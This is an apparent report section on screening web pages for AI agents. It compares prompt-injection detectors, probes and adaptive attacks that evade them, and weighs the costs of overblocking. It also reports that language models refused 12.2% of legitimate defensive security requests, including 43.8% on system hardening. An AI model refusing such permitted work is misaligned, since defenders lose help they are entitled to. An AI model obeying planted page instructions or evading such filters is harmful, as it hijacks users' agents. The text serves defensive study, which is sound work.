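Next, the filter splits long documents, because a detector can process only a limited amount of text at once. For *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for browser agents on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. At that size, a research paper of 125,000 tokens makes 16 pieces. The pieces should overlap so that a cut doesn't split an instruction. Each additional piece also raises the chance of a false alarm. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces would flag about 15% of harmless 16-piece papers if its errors were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.15).

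A fast, cheap detector then checks every piece and sends the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate one. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) puts the time for this later check at about a second per item when a language model does it. The first detector doesn't block anything, so its false alarms only add delay and expense. Its misses are more serious because nothing checks those pieces again. A deployer should therefore set the first detector to flag too much rather than too little, and rely on the second to clear harmless text.

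In the last step, the software can pass the page to the model, cut the suspicious part, provide a summary instead, or refuse the page. Cutting works only if the detector can locate the suspicious passage. Summaries are a partial remedy, as AgentREVEAL showed. After a refusal, the software should tell the model that a filter blocked the page, so that the model can look for another source instead of treating the page as empty.

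### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | How it decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Looks for listed phrases | Very fast, and easy to inspect | Misses new wording |
| Small trained classifier | Scores text by its resemblance to labelled examples | Cheap enough to run on every page | Often fails on text unlike its examples |
| Large model as judge | Reads the page and answers a question about it | Needs no special training | Slow, and the page can try to influence it |
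| Probe | Scores the model's own activations as it processes the page | Reuses computation the model does anyway | Needs access to the model's internals |

Khodayari and colleagues used keyword rules because other methods required too many resources for a search of that size. Their algorithm looks for every listed phrase in a single pass through the text. Phrase lists suit the injections the search found, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. However, the search could only find injections that contained a listed phrase, so it can't be used to determine how many others a phrase list would miss.

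Many of the matches were false alarms, but they made up only one page in about 110,000, a far lower false positive rate than that of any trained filter described below.

Small classifiers can be set too strictly or too loosely. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, so it runs quickly on modest hardware. On 1,000 test pages, half with planted instructions, the first version caught 93.4% of the attacks but also flagged about 81% of the harmless pages. The second version flagged about 1% of the harmless pages but caught only 2.6% of the attacks. (The false positive rates follow from the accuracy figures that Chen and colleagues report.)

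General-purpose models do better at classifying pages. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 3,000 pages, half of which were hostile. The rates below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Judge | Hostile pages missed | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 8.3% | 0.7% |

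The open-weight Gemma model missed slightly more hostile pages than GPT-5.4 but flagged far fewer harmless ones, so the more expensive judge isn't always the better choice.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of the page's words. Anthropic runs probes in many of its products to flag text in tool results that looks like a planted instruction. A probe can't keep a page from the model, because it works only after the model has processed the text. But when a probe flags a page, the software can still stop the model's next action, or remove the page from the context and repeat the step.

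### Planted instructions and hazardous subjects

A filter for planted instructions has to recognise attempts to redirect the model. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that instructs an agent to do something other than what its user requested, so a note reminding colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop is not an injection, even though it is an instruction. The page's subject hardly matters, since a recipe can contain an injection as easily as a chemistry paper can. Developers therefore train these filters on pages with and without planted instructions.

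A filter for hazardous knowledge has to classify text by both subject and level of detail. Its training examples must include harmless text on the same subjects as the hazardous text, or it will learn to block those subjects entirely. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was built for the same task.

A detector built to find harmful content can fail badly at finding planted instructions, and vice versa. Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught only 23.2% of the hostile pages in WARD's test set and 0.3% of those in a public set of attacks that use pop-up windows. These pages contained no dangerous subject matter. A filter that looks for planted instructions would likewise let through a page that only explains how to make a weapon.

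The two filters also need different information about the user. Hardly anyone wants a stranger's instructions to take over their assistant, so a deployer can apply the same rule against injections to every user. But a page on virus cultivation may be essential to a vaccine researcher and alarming when another user reads it. The page doesn't show who is reading it, so the deployer has to give the filter the user's request and, where possible, their verified role. Including the request made a large difference in AgentREVEAL.

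A deployer can apply different safeguards to different groups of users. Anthropic released one of its 2026 models in two configurations, and only one of them, Claude Fable 5, is for general use. One of Fable 5's safeguards covers the development of advanced language models and switches to an Opus model when triggered. A deployer could also hand a request to another model instead of refusing a page, if that model is less able to turn the page into something dangerous.

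### Two filters for browser agents

WebAgentGuard (April 2026) and WARD (May 2026) both check a page's text and screenshot for planted instructions. Eight researchers worked on both projects, most of them at the National University of Singapore.

To train WebAgentGuard, its developers had GPT-5 write web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles. They made hostile versions by inserting instructions from a public collection at random positions. The filter first learned to imitate GPT-5's written reasoning about 1,921 pages. It was then trained on 3,454 more, with a reward for each correct verdict in the required format. There are versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

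WARD has a much larger training set, with 177,585 examples, and smaller models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. For some examples, the team inserted attacks into real pages from 709 addresses, as banners, pop-ups or notifications. For the rest, they built imitation email, messaging, shopping and social media sites and put the attacks in messages, posts and product descriptions. The harmless examples also had text inserted in the same kinds of places, but it contained no attempt to redirect the agent. The team then trained WARD for two more rounds, one on attacks aimed at the filter itself and one on attacks that another model kept rewriting until they got past it.

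The table gives miss rates for the larger version of each filter. WebAgentGuard has two columns because the team measured it again for the WARD paper.

| Test | WebAgentGuard, first paper | WebAgentGuard, WARD paper | WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard's own test pages | 1.6% | not tested | not tested |
| WARD's own test pages | not tested | 14.8% | 0.3% |
| Pop-up attacks | 9.8% | 23.9% | 0% |
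| Attacks in web forms (EIA) | 6.3% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Attacks visible on screen (VPI-Bench) | 12.4% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Attacks in posts (WASP) | not tested | 41.7% | 0% |

WebAgentGuard did much worse on pages other than its own synthetic ones. The WARD paper doesn't explain why its figures for WebAgentGuard, the older filter, are worse than the original ones, so the gap between the two filters may be partly due to a difference in setup. WARD missed no attacks in WASP or VPI-Bench, but both tests are small enough that its true miss rate could be above zero. It could be up to about 3.5% based on the 84 hostile pages in WASP, and up to about 1% based on the 306 cases in VPI-Bench.

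To measure false positives, Cao and colleagues ran both filters alongside agents on WebArena, a set of ordinary web tasks, and assumed every page was harmless. With GPT-4o as the agent, WARD wrongly flagged about 0.25% of the 7,605 steps. The smaller version of WebAgentGuard flagged 7.2%, and the larger one flagged 13.1%. Cao and colleagues were testing their own system, WARD, but the older paper's results for pop-up attacks on popular websites also imply that the larger WebAgentGuard flagged about 8% of the harmless pages.

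WARD loses this advantage on its own test set, where the larger versions of WARD and WebAgentGuard each flagged 19 of the 1,500 harmless pages, or 1.3%. WARD's rate there is five times its rate on WebArena, probably because those pages contain inserted notices that resemble attacks. WebAgentGuard's rate on WebArena also varied by site, from 4.6% on Wikipedia pages to 19.6% on a forum. A deployer therefore can't assume that either filter's published false positive rate will hold on other pages.

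Both filters examine a page while the agent reads it and chooses its next action. The software carries out that action only if the filter approves. WebAgentGuard is designed to request the user's permission when it flags a page, and to end the task if the user refuses. Running the filter alongside the agent adds no delay as long as the filter finishes first, but it means the agent reads the page before the filter has approved it.

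To keep a flagged page out of the context, the software has to wait for the filter's result before passing the page on. WARD takes about 2.4 seconds per page, which would add two minutes to a 50-page task. For WebAgentGuard, the first paper reports 2.2 seconds for the smaller version and 3.2 for the larger, while the WARD paper reports about 9 to 10 seconds for both. At the speeds in the WARD paper, WebAgentGuard would be slower than most of the agents it screens pages for. WebAgentGuard generates about three times as much reasoning as WARD before classifying a page, but that can't explain why the two papers report different times for the same filter.

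More reasoning didn't always help WebAgentGuard. In two failures that its developers examined, its reasoning identified the planted instruction at first, then lost track of it, and the page was classified as harmless. WARD's published failure involved a user looking for second-hand bicycles on a page of classified advertisements. The page contained an added box of invented listings that looked like a normal feature of the site. Cao and colleagues point out that a stricter filter would also block many genuine features like it. The box was closer to a false claim than to an instruction, and detecting a false claim requires knowing the facts as well as what is on the page.

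### How a probe can pass its test for the wrong reason

WebAgentGuard's harmless training pages contained no inserted text, so the filter could have learned to treat any out-of-place text as an attack. This might explain its false alarms on the forum, though the team didn't test this. Kale and Vishwanath measured a similar problem in probes.

Their study, published in October 2026, used six open-weight models and the public benchmark AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the usual test, a probe scores many moments in recorded tasks, each just before the agent acts. At some of these moments, the agent has just read an injection. The harmless cases are other moments from the same attacked tasks, so they differ from the attacks in timing and amount of text, as well as in whether the agent has just read an injection.

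Kale and Vishwanath built a rival detector that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output, and no information about the model or the meaning of the text. They compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their detector scored between 0.91 and 0.98, while real probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The benchmark's injections appear at predictable points and usually lengthen the text, so a detector can score well without detecting the injections themselves.

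The researchers then wrote harder harmless cases. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tested ordinary instructions addressed to people, like the note about the laptop. The table shows the median share flagged across the six models, at the default setting and in applications included in the probes' training data.

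| Case | Standard probe | New probe, with twins and look-alikes in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% |
| Instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

The standard probes had learned something about injections, since they scored the attack higher than its clean twin in most cases (AUROC 0.87). But their scores also depended on position in the conversation and on formatting. Including twins in the training data mainly corrected the dependence on position, and including look-alikes mainly corrected the dependence on formatting.

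These false alarms add work for the second check. If 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, the standard probe at its default setting would send about 315,000 of every million outputs for checking, compared with 74,000 for the new probe. At one second per output, checking would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the new one.

The choice of training data matters less at a stricter threshold. When the researchers set each probe to flag 1% of normal outputs from the training applications, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard one caught 79%. Most of that gain came from a different way of fitting the classifier, which caught 91% with the old training data. In applications outside the training set, the new probe caught 82% and the standard one 80%. When the researchers set the threshold on each new application's own traffic, the new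 probe caught 74% and the standard one 87%.

The new training data has therefore been shown to reduce false alarms, but it is less certain to reduce missed attacks. It also helped a simple classifier that reads only the text, cutting its false alarm rate on look-alikes from 81% to 4% in familiar applications, so a deployer without access to a model's activations can use the same method.

All these results come from one artificial benchmark. It reuses the same attacker accounts within an application, so a probe may have learned some of those accounts' names. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it.

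### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Most published miss rates come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can see whether an attack works and change it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against injections and against users who try to get forbidden answers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. When attackers adapted to each defence, the rates were above 90% for most of them. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

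Two of the defeated defences were simple ways of arranging the prompt. One, spotlighting, marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a version of it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues built their own version of spotlighting, so the figures don't measure Microsoft's product, which also has a separate filter called Prompt Shields.

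Cao and colleagues tested filters using another group's attack system. Across 1,700 cases, adaptive attacks succeeded 92% of the time against two existing defences, Prompt Guard and PromptArmor, and 46% against a third, DataSentinel. They succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD. WARD had not been trained on this attack system or this kind of task, so the result is encouraging. But the attacker had a limited number of tries, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should withstand an attacker with far greater resources before anyone calls it robust.

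An attacker can also target the filter itself, so a filter that reads untrusted text needs the same protection as the model behind it. WebAgentGuard withstood one fixed attack of this kind in its developers' tests. When Cao and colleagues tried a different one on WARD's test pages, the larger WebAgentGuard missed 77% of the attacks instead of 15%. WARD missed none, but only because of its extra training. Without that training, the larger version of WARD missed 83% of one set of attacks that it had previously caught all of.

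Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 shows what probes add to a commercial model. An outside company's adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios against models with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
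| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

In all three models, the probes stopped about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. They were less effective against repeated attempts, because an attacker with 200 tries needs only one success, and Opus 4.8 still failed in 15 of the 40 scenarios with probes on. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since Opus 5 without probes did better than Opus 4.8 with them. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so an attacker that adapted directly to these models and their probes might succeed more often.

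Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing an earlier system card, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios.

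Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real attacks because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This reasoning is fair for someone who plants a page and hopes that an assistant will find it. It applies less well when anyone can download the filter, because an attacker can then practise on a private copy without being noticed. In some products, Anthropic backs up its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

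### What the error rates mean for a deployer

Even without an attacker who adapts, false alarms will far outnumber real ones in ordinary browsing. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is hostile and that a filter catches 95% of hostile pages. These inputs are illustrative. Out of a million pages, 100 are hostile, and the filter catches 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 9,999 harmless pages, so the share of alarms that are real is:

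95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

With a false positive rate of 0.25%, the filter flags about 2,500 harmless pages, and the share of flagged pages that are hostile rises to about 3.7%. Someone who reviewed every alarm would still find about 26 harmless pages for each hostile one, and might soon start approving pages without reading them.

The result depends heavily on how common hostile pages are, so the next table varies their share while keeping the 95% catch rate. The first row uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. The last row is close to a published estimate for CVs that Kale and Vishwanath report.

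| Share of pages that are hostile | Real alarms, 1% false positive rate | Real alarms, 0.25% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 79% |

A filter that is a nuisance for a general research assistant could therefore work well for an agent that screens job applications.

For the user, what matters is how often a filter interrupts a task. If an agent reads 50 harmless pages and the filter's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is:

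- at a 1% false positive rate: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%
- at a 0.25% false positive rate: 1 − 0.9975⁵⁰ ≈ 12%

At the 7% that Cao and colleagues measured for the smaller WebAgentGuard, the chance would be about 97%. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that misjudges one page of a forum will probably misjudge others with the same layout. False blocks would then affect fewer tasks, but some tasks would fail every time.

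A second check on the pages flagged by the first can remove most of the false blocks. Suppose, again for illustration, that the first check flags 1% of harmless pages and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those. Only 0.05% of harmless pages are then blocked, and the chance of a false block in a 50-page task falls from 39% to about 2.5%. But if each check catches only 95% of the hostile pages it sees, adding the second nearly doubles the share missed, from 5% to 9.75%.

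## What blocking costs in usefulness, and the alternatives

Wrongly blocking a page does little harm if the model could have answered without it. Researchers can check how often this is true by asking the same questions again with search turned off.

### Turning search off

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research with and without web search on the six tests they had checked for leaked answers.

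| Test | Correct, search off | Correct, search on |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% |

Leaked answers inflate some of these gains, most on MedMCQA, where the agent got 481 of the 507 leaked questions right. If those questions were of average difficulty, it would have got about 367 right without search, so the leaks added at most 114 correct answers, or about 5 of the 15 points gained. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, and the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Unless the detector missed a great many leaks, nearly all of that gain was legitimate.

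The gain was small on MedQA, where the model could already answer most of the questions from memory. Valyu, the agent that appears to search only curated sources, got 87 of the first 100 MedQA questions right, compared with 93 for Step and 99 for Gemini. This gap doesn't measure how much restricting search reduces accuracy, because the products use different models and Gemini did almost as well without search.

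Medical exams mostly cover settled knowledge, so they understate what a model loses on recent facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the test was built, such as a newly disclosed software flaw or a sports result. The question writers avoided widely covered events and dropped any question that any of three checkers could solve within 30 minutes. All 11 models scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it.

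The scores are near zero because the questions were written so that older information couldn't answer them. The scores don't show how often real users ask such questions.

### When search makes answers worse

Search can also lower accuracy. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote 254 questions for which a search engine returns conflicting, outdated or irrelevant pages. Some models used ChatGPT's built-in search, and the researchers pasted Google results into the prompt for others.

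| Model | Source of the results | Correct, no search | Correct, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pasted into the prompt | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Pasted into the prompt | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in search | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | Built-in search | 37.8% | 63.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's score fell most on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions whose answers change within a year, it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Elsewhere the paper gives a smaller overall fall for this model, from 19.3% to 15.4%. Results that contained no right answer did somewhat more damage than results that mixed right and wrong ones.

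GPT-5's large gain suggests that newer models cope much better with poor search results, but Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and can't rule out that it found them online.

A filter that removed only useless pages would improve answers. GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly when it received only pages that supported the answer, compared with 20.5% when it searched for itself. Irrelevant pages hurt weaker models most. With the useful page placed first, raising the number of distracting pages from 12 to 30 cut GPT-4o mini's score from 24.0% to 3.9%, but GPT-4.1 mini's only from 32.7% to 29.5%. Anthropic's dynamic filtering likewise aims to improve answers by removing useless material. But a filter for dangerous or hostile text doesn't select for usefulness, and may remove the only page that had the answer.

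### Overblocking

Overblocking means blocking pages that the deployer had no reason to keep out. Schools and libraries had this problem long before chatbots. *See No Evil* (2002) summarises a study that the Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a US health research organisation, commissioned from the University of Michigan. The researchers tested six filtering programs on searches for pornography and for 24 health topics.

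| Filter setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked | Sexual health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | About 9% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | Nearly 25% | About half |

The figures for pornography come from PBS, those for health sites from Kaiser Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*, and those for sexual health from The Advocate's *Study* (2002).

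Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest blocked 4 more of every 100 pornographic sites and about 23 more of every 100 health sites. Victoria Rideout, a vice president of the foundation, concluded that "a little filtering is probably OK", according to Government Technology. The filters are long obsolete, and a modern language model should be much better at telling a sexual health page from pornography. But a deployer tightening a filter today should still compare how many more unwanted pages and how many more useful pages it blocks, because the average error rate doesn't show this.

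When a filter removes the page with the answer but leaves search running, the model may do worse than with no search at all. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this on an older set of questions with a fixed collection of documents, removing every document that supported the right answer and leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models had four attempts at each question. On average, they answered 26.1% of questions correctly at least once without search, but only 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. One model, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

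The models had apparently abandoned correct answers they could have given from memory. The score counts only correct answers, so a confident mistake scores the same as a report that the search found nothing, even though many deployers would accept such a report. The experiment is also an extreme case, since a real filter seldom removes every page that supports an answer. It is closest to ordinary use when a fact is obscure and appears on only one or two sites. Telling the model that a filter has withheld a page might help it fall back on what it knows, but the experiment didn't test this.

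### Who loses dual-use pages

Dual-use material helps people protect something and helps others attack it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests to language models from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague advice that avoided the details as a refusal.

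The refusal rate was highest for some of the most important work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused no requests about reading logs. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date and a deployer should measure those of current models.

The study counted refused requests, and a page filter could behave differently. But it would face the same difficulty, because a page on removing an intruder's software shares most of its vocabulary with one on installing it. Deleting a few words from a keyword list wouldn't solve this. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals fairly well from a numerical summary of a request's meaning (AUROC 0.83), but barely better than chance from the presence of attack terms and claims of authorisation (0.57).

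Blocking mainly hinders defenders. An attacker can switch to a model without safeguards, while a company's security staff usually have to use the approved one. If the model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it, but an agent handling an intrusion by itself may skip the step and leave the system exposed.

Withholding information from a model can also harm people who never use it. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, an online post, proposes keeping offensive security material out of training data. One commenter objected that the resulting models would write insecure code, which criminals could exploit, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning. The author replied that the training data could still cover common mistakes and how to avoid them, which programmers need to know, while leaving out methods of attack and details of individual past flaws.

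This distinction is reasonable for training but harder to apply to live reading. A programming assistant choosing between versions of a software library needs to know which have published flaws, but the notice that lists those flaws is also useful to an attacker.

Other professions have similar needs. Biosafety staff read about how pathogens escape from laboratories, and a journalist who covers the Pravda network has to read its stories. People who study AI systems would lose papers that quote planted instructions, and they would also lose pages about BrowseComp if a deployer copied Anthropic's phrase rule from testing into an ordinary product. Any estimate of these losses is a guess, because Campbell and colleagues' count covers only security.

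### Who writes the list

A company that blocks sites for its own staff affects only them. But when the developer of a popular assistant blocks sites using a private list, it limits what millions of people can learn through the assistant, and most of them will not know that the list exists.

In 2003, Techdirt's *Internet Filters Block Valuable Data, Too* already objected that filter companies disclosed little about what they blocked and chose subjective default settings. The article was commenting on an opinion piece by a Kaiser Family Foundation executive. Paul Resnick, a co-author of the health study, told PBS that schools and libraries should decide their settings through a "public and open process".

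Defenders of blocking reply that someone always selects what readers see. Search engines rank pages, and librarians and editors have guided readers for much longer. *Setting the Public Agenda for Online Health Search*, a white paper, describes health "gateways" that accept or reject sites by preset criteria. Defenders see a blocklist as another such selection, with the advantage that it is written down.

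The reply is right that selecting sources isn't objectionable in itself. But people can still find a page that ranks low in a search engine, and they can see the competing results. An assistant's user often sees one answer, with no sign that a filter removed a source.

Disclosure would deal with much of this. The assistant could tell the user that a filter withheld a page and why, and could give the address if the page is dangerous only to models. The company could also publish the categories it blocks and let site owners appeal. Publishing the full list of blocked pages is harder to justify, because it would lead people to hazardous pages and show attackers when to move to a new domain. An outside auditor could inspect the list in private.

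### A rule for deciding what to block

A deployer can compare the harm that blocking prevents with the value it destroys. Blocking a class of pages is worthwhile when

q × L × r > v

Here q is the chance that one visit to such a page causes harm, and L is the loss if it does, so q × L is the average harm per visit. Blocking removes a share r of that harm, and v is the value lost per blocked visit. If the model can find an equally good page elsewhere, v is close to zero.

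The figures in this table are invented.

| Pages and use | q | L | r | q × L × r | v | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts, read by an agent that can send email | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 0.8 | $0.40 | $0.10 | Yes |
| The same adverts, read by a chatbot that can't act | 1 in 1,000 | $5 | 0.8 | $0.004 | $0.10 | No |
| A propaganda network, read by a news assistant | 1 in 20 | $5 | 0.5 | $0.125 | $0.01 | Yes |
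| Encyclopedia articles on a pathogen, read by a general assistant | 1 in 1 million | $1 million | 0.02 | $0.02 | $0.20 | No |

The first two rows concern the same pages, but their answers differ because a planted instruction can do much more damage through an agent that sends email.

For hazardous facts available elsewhere, r is small. If a filter blocks one article, the model can read another or answer from memory, and the user can open the article directly. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) measured something close to r in *SafeSearch* by giving harmful requests to two search agents and removing unsafe documents from the search results. Across three sets of requests, this prevented 0.7% to 3.7% of the harmful answers, and in most cases the change was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which probably contains few documents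 dangerous enough to remove, so filtering could prevent a larger share of harmful answers on the open web.

r is larger for planted instructions because the harm depends on the page itself. An order to forward the user's email to a stranger exists only where an attacker has put it. If the filter blocks that page, the model won't find the order in its own memory or on a government website, and the user isn't looking for it. The attacker can still plant it somewhere else, so r stays below 1. For false claims, r depends on how many other sites repeat them.

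The rule is least reliable for rare disasters. If the loss in the last row were $1 billion instead of $1 million, the left side would come to $20 and the rule would favour blocking. Someone who fears a catastrophe can reach that result with almost any value of q. But the same calculation would justify blocking every biology textbook, and if r is zero, no loss is large enough to make blocking worthwhile. The argument over hazardous knowledge therefore depends on whether blocking removes any of the danger, which the SafeSearch figures can't show.

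The choice of class also matters, because q is an average over everything in it. A whole university website has a tiny q and a large v, while a single course page on exploiting a software flaw may have a large q and a tiny v. Users lose the value of a blocked page, but any harm from an open one often falls on strangers, so a deployer that listens only to its users' complaints will block too little of what endangers others.

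Other safeguards can make blocking unnecessary. Suppose the email agent has to ask its user before sending anything, and this cuts the average loss from $500 to $50. The left side of the first row falls to $0.04, which is less than $0.10, so the job adverts are worth leaving unblocked. A deployer should therefore consider these safeguards first, and block only where the remaining harm justifies it.

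### Access for verified users

The same page can be worth blocking for some users but not for others. Biosafety staff vetted by their employer, for example, are less likely than most users to misuse a page about their field, and it is more useful to them. A deployer can check a person's role once and then loosen the content filter for that account. This is easiest inside a company, which already knows what its employees do. A public service would have to ask for evidence, such as an employer's confirmation or a professional registration.

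The user's role has to be checked outside the conversation. In the competition data, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests containing a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. When they reworded the requests to remove the statement, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Judging by the published rates, only about one request in 20 contained such a statement, so the exact figures are uncertain. Attackers also make these claims, which is some reason for models not to rely on them. Software that reads the role from the account avoids the problem, if the model behind the filter also receives the verified role from a trusted source.

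Verifying users excludes people without credentials, such as freelance journalists, students and independent security researchers. It also creates a store of identity records, and criminals may steal or buy verified accounts. It doesn't protect against planted instructions, which can hijack a verified user's agent as easily as anyone else's, and that agent may have access to more valuable systems.

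### Training agents to search safely

SafeSearch, a method described in the paper of the same name by Zhan and colleagues, retrains the model instead of blocking or filtering pages. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and software scores each attempt. They mixed 79,168 ordinary factual questions, scored on whether the answer was correct, with 12,204 harmful requests. An unsafe answer to a harmful request lost 1.5 points, and a safe one earned between 1 and 4, depending on how helpful it was. Each search query also received a small reward if it was safe and a larger penalty if it wasn't.

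One test request asked for the most effective methods of discrimination. An agent trained without the query scores searched for common methods of discrimination and reported them. The SafeSearch agent searched for ways to combat discrimination and reported those instead.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, for agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The WildTeaming requests use tricks such as role-play to get past a model's refusals.

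| Agent and requests | Trained for accuracy only | Same agent with document filter | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Redteaming Resistance | 32.4% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion, StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 35.2% | 3.3% |
| 7 billion, WildTeaming | 87.3% | 85.7% | 15.6% |
| 3 billion, Redteaming Resistance | 51.4% | 49.5% | 14.3% |
| 3 billion, StrongREJECT | 63.5% | 62.1% | 15.0% |
| 3 billion, WildTeaming | 88.6% | 88.0% | 48.9% |

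Zhan and colleagues report that SafeSearch cut harmful answers by over 70%. That is the average, and the cut was only 45% for the smaller agent on WildTeaming. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger agent scored 54.9% with either kind of training. The team also tried a simpler measure, skipping unsafe queries, which worked a little better than filtering documents but far worse than training.

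Much of the improvement came with less searching. The larger SafeSearch agent searched on 5% to 22% of the harmful requests, depending on the set, while the agent trained only for accuracy searched on 63% to 73%. Searching less on these requests is sensible, but it leaves little evidence of how well the agent handles a bad page once it has read one. The tests didn't include planted instructions or false claims. The ordinary questions were trivia, so the tests didn't measure whether the trained agent would refuse a security analyst or a biosafety officer more often.

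Both agents were small, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on a large commercial model with access to the open web. A deployer who rents such a model usually can't retrain it this way, so they have to rely on its developer to do it. Fine-tuning might undo the training in an open-weight model.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

A deployer can also let the model read hostile pages but keep their text away from any component that can use tools. One component, the reader, processes the page and fills in a short form, but has no tools. A second component, the actor, has the tools and works only from the user's request and that form.

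For the heat pump grant, the form might have three fields: an amount, a deadline and the source's web address. Software checks that the amount is a number in a plausible range, that the deadline is a date, and that the address belongs to the ministry. A planted instruction to forward the user's email doesn't fit in any of these fields, so it never reaches the component that could send email. This protection doesn't depend on a detector recognising the attack, which is its main advantage over a content filter.

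An attacker can still make the reader enter the wrong amount. The separation limits the damage to a false value in an expected place. To catch that value, the deployer needs another check, such as a second source.

The form also has to be narrow. If the reader can return a free-text summary, a planted instruction may survive in it and influence the actor. Claude Code's fetch tool has this weakness. Many jobs, such as fixing a program with advice from a forum, need free text. Others can't be planned in advance because each step depends on what the last page contained. For those jobs, a deployer can restrict the tools instead, as OpenAI advises for research that involves private records.

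None of this helps with hazardous knowledge. The user who wants a dangerous fact needs only the reader.

### Asking a person to approve actions

When an agent reads 50 pages to complete a grant application, submitting the form is the only step that is hard to undo. Asking the user to approve the submission takes far less of their attention than asking about every page a filter flags. The request should show what the agent will send, who will receive it and where each figure came from, so that the user can spot mistakes such as a wrong amount.

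A programming agent may run hundreds of commands in an hour, too many for a person to check. The deployer can require approval only for commands that would delete, publish or pay for something, or send data outside the organisation. Some page fetches also need approval, because the web address can contain private details.

Approval works badly when a harmful action looks normal. If a false page has changed the account number on an invoice, the payment request will look like any other unless the user compares it with an earlier one. Approval also gives no protection against a user who wants the harmful result, unless someone else approves the action.

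## Testing and running a filter, with a worked case

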